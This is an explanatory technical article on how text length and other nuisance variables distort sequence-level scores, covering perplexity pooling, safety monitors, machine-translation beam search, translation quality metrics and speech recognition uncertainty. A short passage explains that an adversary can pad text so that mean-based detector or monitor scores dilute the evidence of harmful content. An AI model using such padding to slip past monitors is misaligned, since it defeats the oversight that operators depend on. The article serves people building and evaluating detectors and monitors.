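# Length and other nuisance confounds in sequence-level safety and detection scores

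## How length enters a score computed over a sequence

A sequence-level score is one number that a program computes from all the tokens of a text, or all the frames of a recording, to rank the sequence or decide something about it. A detector of machine-written text flags an essay if its score passes a cut-off. A monitor, a system that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI model in use, flags potentially harmful conversations in much the same way. Translation software uses scores to choose among candidate translations, and uncertainty estimators score a model's answers so that someone can check the doubtful ones.

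Scores computed over a sequence often change with its length even when the property of interest stays the same. Topic, writing style and recording conditions can also affect them. We discuss length first because much of its effect is arithmetic and because a text's writer can often choose it.

### A sentence scored token by token

Language models read text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came is the token log-probability. This is zero for a token the model was certain of and negative otherwise, so it is convenient to flip the sign and call the result surprisal. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

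rOpenSci's software tutorial *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability* runs the small language model GPT-2 on the sentence "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree." The first token gets no score because nothing comes before it, which leaves nine scored tokens. The surprisals below come from the tutorial, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Running sum | Running mean |
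|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.00002 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| doesn | 0.004 | 5.50 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| 't | 0.999 | 0.001 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| fall | 0.03 | 3.60 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| far | 0.05 | 2.91 | 22.9 | 4.6 |
| from | 0.47 | 0.745 | 23.7 | 3.9 |
| the | 0.81 | 0.207 | 23.9 | 3.4 |
| tree | 0.76 | 0.281 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| . | 0.27 | 1.30 | 25.4 | 2.8 |

After "The" almost any noun could follow, so "apple" is expensive. By "from the" the proverb is unmistakable and "tree" costs next to nothing.

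A pooling rule turns the nine numbers into one. Their sum is 25.4, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 110 billion for the whole sentence given its first word. Each additional factor below one shrinks this product, so even an ordinary sentence gets a tiny probability. The mean is 2.8 and the maximum is 10.9. Perplexity, probably the best-known score of this kind, is the exponential of the mean, here about 17. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains it as the model's ability to predict uniformly among a set of tokens. On this sentence, GPT-2's average uncertainty was about the same as for a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks texts exactly as the mean does, so length affects both rankings in the same way.

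Length normalisation is meant to make scores comparable across sequences of different lengths. Its simplest form divides by the number of tokens. In *MARS*, Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) write this as a product of token probabilities, each raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. They object that this gives every token the same weight, however little that token contributes to the meaning of an answer.

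The last two columns of the table show how length affects both the sum and the mean. When the sentence is cut off after "fall", the sum is 20.0 and the mean is 5.0. For the full sentence, the sum rises to 25.4 and the mean drops to 2.8, even though finishing a proverb makes it neither more nor less suspicious.

An operator turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and flagging every sequence that scores above it. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of sequences without the target property that are flagged, and recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of sequences with the property that are flagged. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025)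 uses it to test whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Positive and negative cases can have very different lengths, so a score that tracked only length would do well when the positives tend to be longer.

The null distribution is the distribution of scores among sequences that lack the property. The false-positive rate is the share of that distribution above the threshold, so length can change the false-positive rate by changing the null distribution.

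### Sum, mean and maximum with nothing to detect

Suppose two texts, one of 25 tokens and one of 400, contain nothing to detect, and each token's surprisal is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

| | 25 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 75 | 1,200 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 10 | 40 |
| Expected mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the mean | 0.4 | 0.1 |
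| Chance that at least one token crosses a 1-in-1,000 cut | 2.5% | 33% |

The sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens n, while its standard deviation grows only as √n. The two null distributions are far from overlapping. A threshold between, say, 200 and 1,000 would flag essentially every long text and no short one. The 25-token text would need an average surprisal of 48 per token to reach 1,200.

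The mean is used because its centre stays at 3, but its standard deviation is 2/√n, which shrinks as texts get longer. A threshold of 3.5 is 1.25 standard deviations above the centre for the short text and 5 for the long one, so the false-positive rate changes with length even though the average score does not (threshold drift). Ranking texts of mixed lengths by their means also puts a disproportionate share of short texts at both ends of the list. The same narrowing appears in real prompts. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* plots GPT-2 perplexity against length for 2,000 ordinary prompts from a question-answering dataset. The values mostly run from 10 to 90, but narrow to around 30 to 40 among the longer prompts.

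The maximum rises because a longer text has more chances to contain something odd. If each token crosses a cut with probability p, it stays below with probability 1−p, all n of them stay below with probability (1−p)^n, and at least one crosses with probability

1 − (1−p)^n.

With p = 0.001, this gives the 2.5% and 33% in the table. The shape of the surprisal distribution does not matter, because the cut is defined by how often tokens cross it. Lowering the 400-token text's 33% to 2.5% would require a cut that only about one token in 16,000 crosses.

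A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as one step looks bad in effect uses the maximum of the step scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk this way, as the probability that some step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well language models check reasoning traces for errors. In one condition, the checker saw a trace step by step, gave a decision at every step, and flagged the whole trace if it had flagged any step. The worst checker, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, flagged about 82% of the clean traces, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%. Over 20 independent steps, a false-alarm rate of about 8% per step is enough to reach 82%. The condition also hid later steps from the checker, so the accumulation of false alarms may not fully explain the result. But the gap between the two models suggests that a stepwise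 rule is practical only when the false-alarm rate per step is very low.

### Where real text departs from the example

Real tokens are not independent. A topic persists for pages, and a surprising name is much less surprising the second time it appears. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, measured how far this dependence reaches. They used Google's PaLM 2 model to compute surprisals for the first 2,000 or so tokens of long documents, and estimated a Hurst parameter of H = 0.70 ± 0.09. H is 0.5 for independent draws and approaches 1 as dependence gets stronger.

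The variance of the sum then grows as n^(2H) instead of n, so the standard deviation of the mean falls roughly as n^(−0.3), more slowly than one over the square root of n. A standard deviation of 0.4 at 25 tokens would fall to about 0.17 at 400 tokens, instead of 0.1. H varies with the kind of text. It was 0.79 for computer code and 0.50 for files of unrelated maths questions, which is the value independence would give.

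Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, treat dependence more simply. They write the variance of the mean as σ²/(ρn), where σ is the standard deviation of a single token's score and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of tokens that count as independent. If ρ is fixed, the square-root law still holds and only the constant changes. If dependence is long-range, ρ falls as texts grow. Their measurements fall between these two cases. For human-written passages under GPT-2, the standard deviation of the mean log-probability fell from 1.37 at 10 tokens to 0.42 at 200, where the square-root law predicts 0.31. Some of that gap may come from differences between passages in their underlying averages, which longer texts do not remove, rather than from dependence between neighbouring tokens.

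When a text's score is the maximum over its n tokens, and each token crosses the threshold with probability p, 1−(1−p)^n usually overstates the share of texts with at least one crossing. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but surprising tokens come in bursts, so the crossings are concentrated in fewer texts. The share can't exceed np, however the tokens depend on each other.

The more awkward departure is that the mean's expected value changes with length. In Janga and Zhan's data, the average surprisal of human text was 5.48 over the first 10 tokens and 3.46 over the first 200. (News articles nearly drop out of the sample at 200 tokens, so the changing mix of texts may explain a little of the shift.) The main cause, as in the proverb, is that early tokens have less context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a model's loss, which is its average surprisal,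 falls roughly as a power of the token's position, but left open whether this was due to language or the model's architecture.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give good grounds for blaming language. They model the entropy of the next token, its expected surprisal under the true distribution of the text, as

H_n − H_∞ ≈ n^(−γ)

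up to a constant factor, where n is the number of preceding tokens and H_∞ the floor that remains with unlimited context. (H here is entropy and has nothing to do with Hurst's parameter.) On a set of short children's-style stories they estimated γ at 0.325 across three model designs, with little difference between them, and on Wikipedia articles at 0.265. They fitted the exponent to short contexts. If the Wikipedia value held further out, the part of the mean surprisal above the floor would roughly halve between 25 and 400 tokens, which is slow enough that texts of quite ordinary lengths would still differ.

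The score can change even when the text stays the same. Hugging Face's page on perplexity scores one Wikipedia test set twice with the same model. Perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and each block is scored without the text before it. It is 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that nearly every token has at least 512 tokens before it.

A score's average does not have to shift with length. Binoculars, a detector that contrasts perplexity across two models, had an average score of 0.899 on human text at every length Janga and Zhan tried, presumably because missing context affects both models and the effects cancel. The spread of its scores still changed with length.

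For ordinary scores on model-written text, the sum and the mean tend to move in opposite directions as the text gets longer. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) scored up to 2,000 outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on each of several tasks. Uncertainty computed from the probability of the whole sequence rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. Dividing by length therefore reversed the length effect without removing it.

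### Nuisance, confound or evidence

Whether such a drift is an error depends on how length relates to the property being scored. A nuisance variable is a feature that affects the score but isn't what the score is meant to measure. In translation, for example, Vashurin and colleagues found almost no relation between length and quality, as measured by three quality metrics. This makes sense, since the source sentence largely determines the translation's length. If a score rates longer translations as more doubtful, that drift is therefore an error.

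A confound is a nuisance variable that also correlates with the label, so a score can look accurate by tracking it. Answer length can become a confound through the way answers are labelled. Researchers often mark a model's answer right or wrong automatically, by its word overlap with a reference answer, and Santilli and colleagues found that a common overlap measure favours short answers. Sequence probability favours short answers too, so the score and the label agree for a reason unrelated to correctness, and this agreement raises AUROC. Two baselines that used only answer length were competitive under labels of this sort, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Such judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers.

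Length can also be real evidence that an answer is wrong. On school-level maths problems, Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as answers got longer, probably because harder problems take more steps and each step can go wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone predicted errors on a maths benchmark with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. Length worked just as well for models without the extra training that produces reasoning models (0.878 on average, against 0.872 with it), although Devic and colleagues had credited the signal to that training. Removing length from an uncertainty score on such a task therefore discards useful information. But on benchmarks it had not been fitted on, the length signal lost between 0.079 and 0.220 of AUROC, the worst result of any signal in the study.

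A correlation on a test set cannot show whether length is evidence of an error or a nuisance, but an intervention can help. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that length alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.70 in reasoning traces that three models produced naturally. They then took 24 easy factual questions and inserted up to 20,000 tokens of irrelevant, predictable filler before the model's answer, which they held fixed so that correctness could not change. Summed surprisal rose because every filler token added a positive term, while the averaged scores fell towards the filler's own value. Two scores that use a single position, the first token or the end of the reasoning, barely moved or soon levelled off. Length was informative in the natural traces, where it came from the model's own reasoning, but was purely a nuisance in the padded ones,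 where the researchers set it independently of the answer.

This is also why the distinction matters when an adversary can choose the length. Even length that is evidence in ordinary text stops being evidence when the writer chooses it with the detector in mind. Someone who adds padding, meaning text that leaves the property unchanged, is applying Braun and colleagues' intervention to someone else's detector. If the score is a mean, padding dilutes a short piece of evidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses maxima instead because of this problem. With a sum or a maximum, however, harmless length produces false alarms, and raising the threshold to stop them lowers recall.

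## Choosing a length normalisation: the record in machine translation

Neither the sum nor the mean makes scores comparable across lengths, and translation researchers have spent about a decade trying alternatives. Unlike people who build detectors, they had reference translations that showed roughly how long the output should have been, so they could soon see when a correction was too weak or too strong.

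### Beam search and the empty translation

A neural translation model generates its output one token at a time, with each token's probability conditioned on the source sentence and the output so far. A special token marks the end of the sentence. The score s of a finished translation is the sum of its token log-probabilities, including that of the end token.

Scoring every possible translation is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more outputs of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. The usual shortcut is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates, called the beam size. At each step it extends every unfinished candidate by every token and keeps the best-scoring results. Finished candidates stay in the list unextended, and in the simplest version the search stops when one of them has the highest score. Beam search with a beam size of 1 is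 greedy search.

In neural machine translation, quality began to fall somewhere beyond a beam of 5 or 10, even though a wider beam finds higher-scoring translations. Older statistical systems used beams of 100 to 500. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) explain the decline by noting that a wider beam comes across the end token earlier and that shorter finished candidates have better scores.

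Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, show how this happens on a sentence whose correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". At the first position, the model gave the end token a log-probability of −10.1, which is therefore the score of the empty translation. Each added token lowers a translation's score, so a real translation can outrank the empty one only if its total log-probability stays above −10.1. The correct translation had fallen below that by its third token. To rank the two correctly, the model would have to set the end token's probability at the first position according to the total log-probability of a translation it has not yet generated.

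A narrow beam hides the problem. The end token ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a beam of 10 or 100 drops the empty translation at the first step, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it.

BLEU measures word-sequence overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system, it fell from 24.9 at a beam width of 10 to 22.5 at 150 and 3.7 at 1,000. At 1,000, 37.3% of the outputs were empty and the total output was 31% as long as the references. When the output is shorter than the references, BLEU multiplies the score by exp(1 − 1/r), where r is the ratio of output length to reference length. At r = 0.31 this factor is about 0.11, enough to account for nearly all of the drop. On sentences of ten words or fewer, BLEU fell by less than two points with the same increase in beam width.

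### What an exact search found

Even a beam of 1,000 only approximates an exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true best-scoring output for each of 2,169 English sentences under an English–German model. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's score, so their search can discard any partial translation that scores below the best finished one, along with all its continuations.

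The model's best-scoring output was the empty translation for 51.8% of sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3, although it missed the best-scoring output for 57.7% of sentences. With three other models, the empty translation scored best for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. It almost always scored best for source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

Ruling out the empty translation did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required at least a quarter of the source length, many outputs came out at only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. They also tried fixing the length outright and dividing the score by it:

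| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10, summed score | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, summed score | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, held to the beam output's length | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, held to the reference length | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam of 10, score divided by length | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, score divided by length | 36.4 | 1.03 |

These figures cover only 48.3% of the test set, because the researchers dropped any sentence that took more than a day. The sentences they kept were much easier, since exact search scored 27.2 on them and 2.1 on the full set. They had probably dropped most of the long sentences.

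Still, the table shows fairly clearly that the summed score fails when it compares outputs of different lengths. It works tolerably for outputs of equal length, since finding the true optimum does no harm when the length is fixed. Dividing by length removes most of the harm, although it made ordinary beam search slightly worse.

Training data need not contain any empty outputs, so it is odd that training doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed all empty outputs from their data, but about half of the translations between German and English were still empty at a beam size of 512. They identified two causes for this.

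One is label smoothing, a common training technique that sets a target probability of, say, 90% for the correct token and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. This slightly lowers the probability of every correct token, and the effect adds up with length. Without smoothing, a correct German–English translation had a negative log-probability of about 0.40 per token, and the empty translation had a total of 8.94. A 20-token translation therefore totalled 8.0 and beat the empty one, since lower is better. With smoothing, the figures were 0.51 and 9.41, so the same translation totalled 10.2 and lost. On these averages, the empty translation wins once the correct one is longer than about 22 tokens without smoothing, or 18 with it.

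The other cause is that one end token closes sentences of every length. When the right length for a translation is uncertain, the model spreads some of the end token's probability to lengths that never occurred in training, including zero. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own end token, the share of empty German–English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. But much of the more general bias towards short outputs remained, and the translations were still only 74% as long as the references.

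### The corrections and where they change the ranking

All the common corrections start from the summed score s of a candidate with m tokens. The simplest divides by length:

s / m

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a softer version, which divides by a penalty that grows more slowly than length:

s / lp, where lp = (5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α

At α = 0 the formula gives the plain sum. Some versions of it use 1 + m instead of Google's published 5 + m. These versions correct for length more strongly, especially among short outputs. Google's full score also adds a coverage penalty, controlled by a second parameter β, for source words to which the model's attention mechanism gave little weight.

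A word reward adds a constant γ for every token:

s + γm

Murray and Chiang tune γ by translating a small development set, comparing the lengths and updating

γ ← γ + η(reference length − output length),

where η is a step size. If outputs are too short the reward rises, and if they are too long it falls.

Yang and colleagues predict the right length L for each source sentence with a small neural network that reads the translation model's internal representation of the source. (Speech recognisers have explicit length models too.) One of their scores pays the reward only up to that length:

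s + γ · min(m, L)

Another, BP-Norm, borrows BLEU's penalty for brevity and needs no γ:

s / m + min(1 − L/m, 0)

An invented example shows how differently these rules behave. Suppose the predicted length L is 18 tokens. A truncated translation has 10 tokens and a score of −7, while the full translation has 20 tokens and a score of −9. A third candidate repeats itself for 40 tokens and scores −16, which is high for its length because repeated words are easy to predict.

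| Rule | Truncated (10) | Full (20) | Repetitive (40) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −7.0 | −9.0 | −16.0 | Truncated |
| Google, α = 0.2 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −10.7 | Truncated |
| Google, α = 0.6 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −4.8 | Full |
| Division by length | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.40 | Repetitive |
| Word reward, γ = 0.3 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | Full |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | Repetitive |
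| Bounded reward, γ = 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 | −5.2 | Full |
| BP-Norm | −1.50 | −0.45 | −0.40 | Repetitive |

With the Google penalty, the full translation scores higher than the truncated one once α exceeds about 0.49, and lower than the repetitive one once α exceeds about 0.98. With 1 + m in the formula, the first threshold falls to about 0.39. The word reward ranks the full translation first only for γ between 0.2 and 0.35. BP-Norm penalises outputs that are too short but not those that are too long.

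The preference for short outputs comes from adding up terms that are never positive, not from beam search itself. Ma, Zheng and Huang (2019), in *Learning to Stop in Structured Prediction for Neural Machine Translation*, explain that systems that search with unrestricted raw scores instead of log-probabilities have the opposite bias and tend to choose longer outputs.

On real systems, any reasonable correction brought a large gain. At a beam of 1,000, Murray and Chiang's tuned reward raised Russian–English BLEU from 3.7 to 25.7, and dividing by length raised it to 25.3. At a beam of 50, the reward scored slightly higher on Russian–English (26.6 against 26.3), and division scored higher on German–English (31.0 against 30.6).

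The reward's tuned value doesn't transfer across language pairs or beam sizes. With the same architecture and beam size, it ranged from about 0.35 for English–French to 1.20 for French–English. Varying the reward from 0 to 1.2 changed German–English BLEU by more than five points. Tuning needed only about 1,000 sentences, but it took nearly 18 hours for the largest model with a beam of 75.

Yang and colleagues found dividing by length less effective. On Chinese–English test data with beam sizes of about 40, it produced outputs at 88% of the reference length and scored 34.3 BLEU, while the Google penalty scored 34.4. BP-Norm reached 99% of the reference length and 36.2 BLEU. Part of division's shortfall came from stopping the search as soon as a finished candidate ranked first. This is safe for the plain sum, which can only fall as a sentence continues, but a mean can rise, so an unfinished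 candidate may still overtake the finished one. A stopping rule that allowed for this raised division's score to 35.1.

Google's results suggest that the correction partly made up for something missing in training. On English–French development data, BLEU was 30.3 with no correction, 31.2 with the best length penalty alone and 31.4 with a mild coverage penalty alone. Combining the two penalties gave no more than 31.4, and applying both at full strength lowered BLEU to 27.2. After further training that rewarded whole translations for their quality, the best correction added only 0.2 points.

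The choice is harder for a detector or monitor. The reward and the predicted length both need a correct target length, and a conversation or an essay has none. Division by length needs no target, which may be why it is so common outside translation. But in the example it is also the rule that favours predictable filler.

### Search, model or decision rule

Researchers disagreed about whether these corrections compensate for a fault in the search or in the model. If the search is at fault, beam size is just another setting to tune. Stahlberg and Byrne argued instead that a system has a faulty model if it works only because its search misses the best-scoring output, and that length normalisation hides the fault.

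Murray and Chiang also blamed the model, specifically its label bias. A model that assigns probabilities step by step cannot later lower the probability of a bad beginning that it scored too highly. In their toy example, a word-by-word translator of the French "un hélicoptère" gives "a" more probability than "an". But the probability of "a" is then split among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while all the probability of "an" goes to "autogyro", so "an autogyro" becomes the most probable translation. The end token is the limiting case, because nothing follows it and its probability is never split.

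Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, reply that this is not label bias in the original sense. The toy translator picks the article before it receives the noun, whereas a normal translation model conditions on the whole source sentence at every step. Murray and Chiang had acknowledged this difference but thought a model could still overestimate the probability of a translation's beginning.

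Eikema and Aziz mainly argue that searching for the most probable output is the wrong decision rule. They sampled translations from their models, choosing each token with the probability the model gave it. On held-out training data, the samples matched the reference lengths reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short. A thousand samples per sentence covered on average only 16% to 58% of the total probability, so the models spread it over a very large number of translations.

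The empty translation appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, and in those cases it appeared only about 1.2 times on average. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' figures, since a log-probability of −8.94 is a chance of about one in 7,600, which would put an empty output in roughly 12% of batches of 1,000. The most probable output can therefore be very rare if every other output is even less probable.

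They proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding instead, which draws a set of samples and outputs the one most similar, on average, to all the others. An empty sample resembles almost nothing else in the set, so it is not selected. With 30 samples, this method scored higher than beam search on METEOR, another overlap measure, for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala (an average of 26.0 against 24.3), but lower between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). METEOR was both the similarity measure and the evaluation metric, which probably favoured the new method.

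Minimum Bayes risk decoding did not remove length bias either. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested it with different similarity measures. On Azerbaijani–English, references averaged 15.5 tokens and random samples 15.2. Beam search averaged 13.6 tokens with the summed score and 14.5 with a normalised one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding averaged between 13.0 and 15.9, depending on whether the similarity measure favoured precision or recall. However, its quality kept improving as the number of samples grew, whereas wide beams make beam search worse.

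Eikema and Aziz seem right that a bad optimum is weak evidence about the model as a whole. The model is still part of the problem, though, because Shi and colleagues removed most of the empty outputs by changing only the training. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a later thesis, also accepts that a model should be judged as a whole distribution, but examines what makes the optimum bad and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

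Translation systems still use beam search and the fixes added to it. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) uses length normalisation because its method compares unfinished candidates of different lengths. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the harm from wide beams as a known limitation. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) uses a beam width of 4 because wider beams gained little BLEU and decoding time rose almost in proportion to width.

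A wider beam can also improve translation. In *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), a system with a beam of 4 stopped mid-word on some short inputs. Widening the beam to 8 removed every such failure in the developers' test set, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough for its score to overtake the fragment's. The developers note that this depends on the length normalisation and the stopping rule as well as the model.

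### Length bias in the scores that judge translations

Developers increasingly choose translations with quality estimation metrics, models that score a translation without a reference, and also use these metrics to filter training data. The scores still depend on length, even though the metrics don't add up token log-probabilities and so avoid the arithmetic that favours empty translations.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested six metrics on documents that had been professionally translated from English into ten languages and then revised. They took the first five segments of each document, where a segment is one or two sentences, and built passages of one to five segments. They treated the translations as error-free, so adding segments should not have changed the score. Two of the metrics were models trained on human ratings. The other four were large language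 models that list a translation's errors, one trained for the task and three prompted with a few examples.

All six models gave lower scores to the five-segment passages in every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, the two models trained on ratings, and 1.7 to 13.5 for the language models. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so the smaller drops could reflect a few real errors that the revisers had missed, but a drop of 13.5 would take more than three minor errors in four extra segments.

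A second experiment varied only the wording of translations. A language model rephrased them, and two bilingual annotators kept the 1,759 pairs whose shorter and longer versions they judged equally good. A metric with no length bias would rate the shorter version better half the time. MetricX-24 did so in 56.4% of cases for translation out of English and 51.9% for translation into English. The corresponding figures for CometKiwi were 50.4% and 60.4%. Two smaller language models stayed within 1.5 percentage points of 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the shorter version better in only 40.6% and 42.2% of cases.

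The penalty on long passages therefore comes mostly from their extra content, and it doesn't predict how a metric will treat a wordier version of the same content. Someone testing a score for length effects needs to run both experiments.

Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty to its training data. Human raters' error points add up over a passage, so long examples without errors are rare, and length is a confound because a model can partly predict the total from it alone. Using a larger model did not reliably help. In the rephrasing test, the average preference for shorter versions was at least as strong for the largest of three model sizes as for the smallest.

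They then trained a version of MetricX to predict error density (total error points divided by the passage's length) instead of total error points, and multiplied its predictions by length when using it. The penalty shrank for passages of more than three segments, which supports their explanation. Regressing a finished score on length is a way to adjust it without retraining.

The change had little effect on accuracy. On one standard measure of agreement with human rankings of translation systems, the retrained model scored 87.8 on single sentences and 84.7 on passages of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 86.9 and 85.9 for the original.

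## Scoring speech: length models, duration and silence

Many speech recognisers generate a transcript token by token until they produce an end token, as translation models do, and they have the same bias towards short outputs. Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, derived a score that corrects this bias without dividing by length or adding a reward for each token.

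### An explicit length model for recognition

Let q(a) be the product of the token probabilities of a transcript a. (Many systems also multiply in the probability from a separate language model, which doesn't affect the derivation.) If the end token is at position N, the transcript has length N, so its probability splits into two factors:

P(a, length N) = P(a | length N) · P(length N)

The first factor is the transcript's share among all transcripts that end at N. With E_N as the sum of q over those transcripts,

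P(a | length N) = q(a) / E_N

For the second factor, let R_N be the sum of q over every hypothesis that reaches position N, whether or not it ends there. A hypothesis that gets that far ends at N with probability e_N = E_N / R_N. To have length N, a transcript must fail to end at every earlier position and then end:

P(length N) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_(N−1)) · e_N

When the two factors are multiplied, E_N cancels:

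P(a, length N) = q(a) / R_N · (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_(N−1))

If the search kept every hypothesis, the product of the brackets would equal R_N and the score would be q(a) again. The correction arises because beam search discards most hypotheses, and Zhou and colleagues compute R_N and the ending probabilities only from the ones it keeps.

Suppose the empty transcript has a probability of 0.00005 and the correct ten-token transcript 0.00001, so the empty one has the higher plain score. At position 1 the beam still holds nearly all the probability, so the empty transcript's share is about 0.00005. By position 10 the search has discarded most alternatives, and the remaining ones have a total probability of, say, 0.00002. The correct transcript has half of that. If the chance of not having ended earlier is 0.9, its final score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A transcript that is far too long also scores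 badly, but because most of the remaining probability belongs to transcripts that ended earlier.

The search can also stop safely once the chance of not having ended falls to the best finished score. A transcript's share can't exceed 1, so no later transcript can beat that score.

Zhou and colleagues tested the score on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with an easier "clean" part and a harder "other" part. The baseline divided scores by length and blocked the end token unless its score was close enough to that of the best alternative. Word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words as a percentage of the words in the reference.

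| Score | Beam size | Word error rate, clean (%) | Word error rate, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Plain | 5,000 | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Division and end-token rule | 64 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Division and end-token rule | 5,000 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Length model | 64 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Length model | 5,000 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

At a beam of 64, the length model is hardly better than the baseline. At a beam of 5,000, the plain score produces output that is too short, and the baseline produces output that is too long. On the harder development recordings, where the references average 17.8 words, the plain score's output averaged 13.2 words, the baseline's 19.3 and the length model's 17.8.

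One recording contains only the words "Glorious London", which have a log-probability of −10.55, or −3.52 per token. With the larger beam, the baseline instead produced "Zarathustra" followed by "de l'oiseau" four times. This output has a much lower total log-probability, −111.39, but a higher one per token, −3.28. Dividing by length therefore favoured predictable repetition in a real system, as it did in the invented translation example.

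The researchers tuned every method at a beam of 64 and kept those settings at a beam of 5,000, so retuning might have recovered some of the baseline's accuracy. The length model wasn't retuned either, though it had only one setting to tune instead of two. They concede that the length model isn't a complete solution, because with very little pruning the score returns to the original, biased probability. The length model also needs a beam full of competitors of the same length, which a detector that receives one finished text doesn't have.

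### Normalised and raw uncertainty

Anyone deciding which finished transcripts to check usually has to choose between the summed score and the mean. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared the two on speech recognition and translation. They trained six copies of a recogniser and ten of an English–German translation model from different random starting points. For each output they computed total uncertainty, based on its negative log-probability under the combined models, and several measures of how much the copies disagreed. They calculated each measure with and without dividing by length.

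To test error detection, they ranked outputs by uncertainty and replaced the most uncertain ones with the references. The prediction rejection ratio is 100% if the ranking matches the true error rates perfectly and 0% if it is no better than random. These are the results for total uncertainty:

| Test set | Raw (%) | Divided by length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 54.4 | 76.0 |
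| Recorded meetings | 26.6 | 66.8 |
| English–German news | 30.7 | 46.6 |

On the meetings, the raw versions of three disagreement measures scored about −1%, no better than a random order, and the normalised versions scored 50% to 54%.

Some of this gain probably comes from how the test measures error. Word error rate is the number of errors per word, whereas a sum of surprisals is closer to a count of expected errors. A long transcript with two mistakes can have a large sum and a low error rate. If the operator cared about the number of mistakes in a transcript, the raw score might do better.

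The other test measured how well uncertainty separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, without using error rates. Normalising usually helped here too. With total uncertainty, the AUROC for telling meeting speech from clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 0.898 to 0.979. For detecting English sentences with shuffled words in the translation model's input, it rose from 0.687 to 0.827.

The exception came when they gave French sentences to the English–German model. The AUROC of total uncertainty fell from 0.509 to 0.217 with normalisation, so the model was usually less uncertain about French than about the English it had trained on. Even the best disagreement measure fell from 0.877 to 0.796. (German input also lowered total uncertainty's AUROC slightly, from 0.371 to 0.349, but normalising improved the disagreement measures there.)

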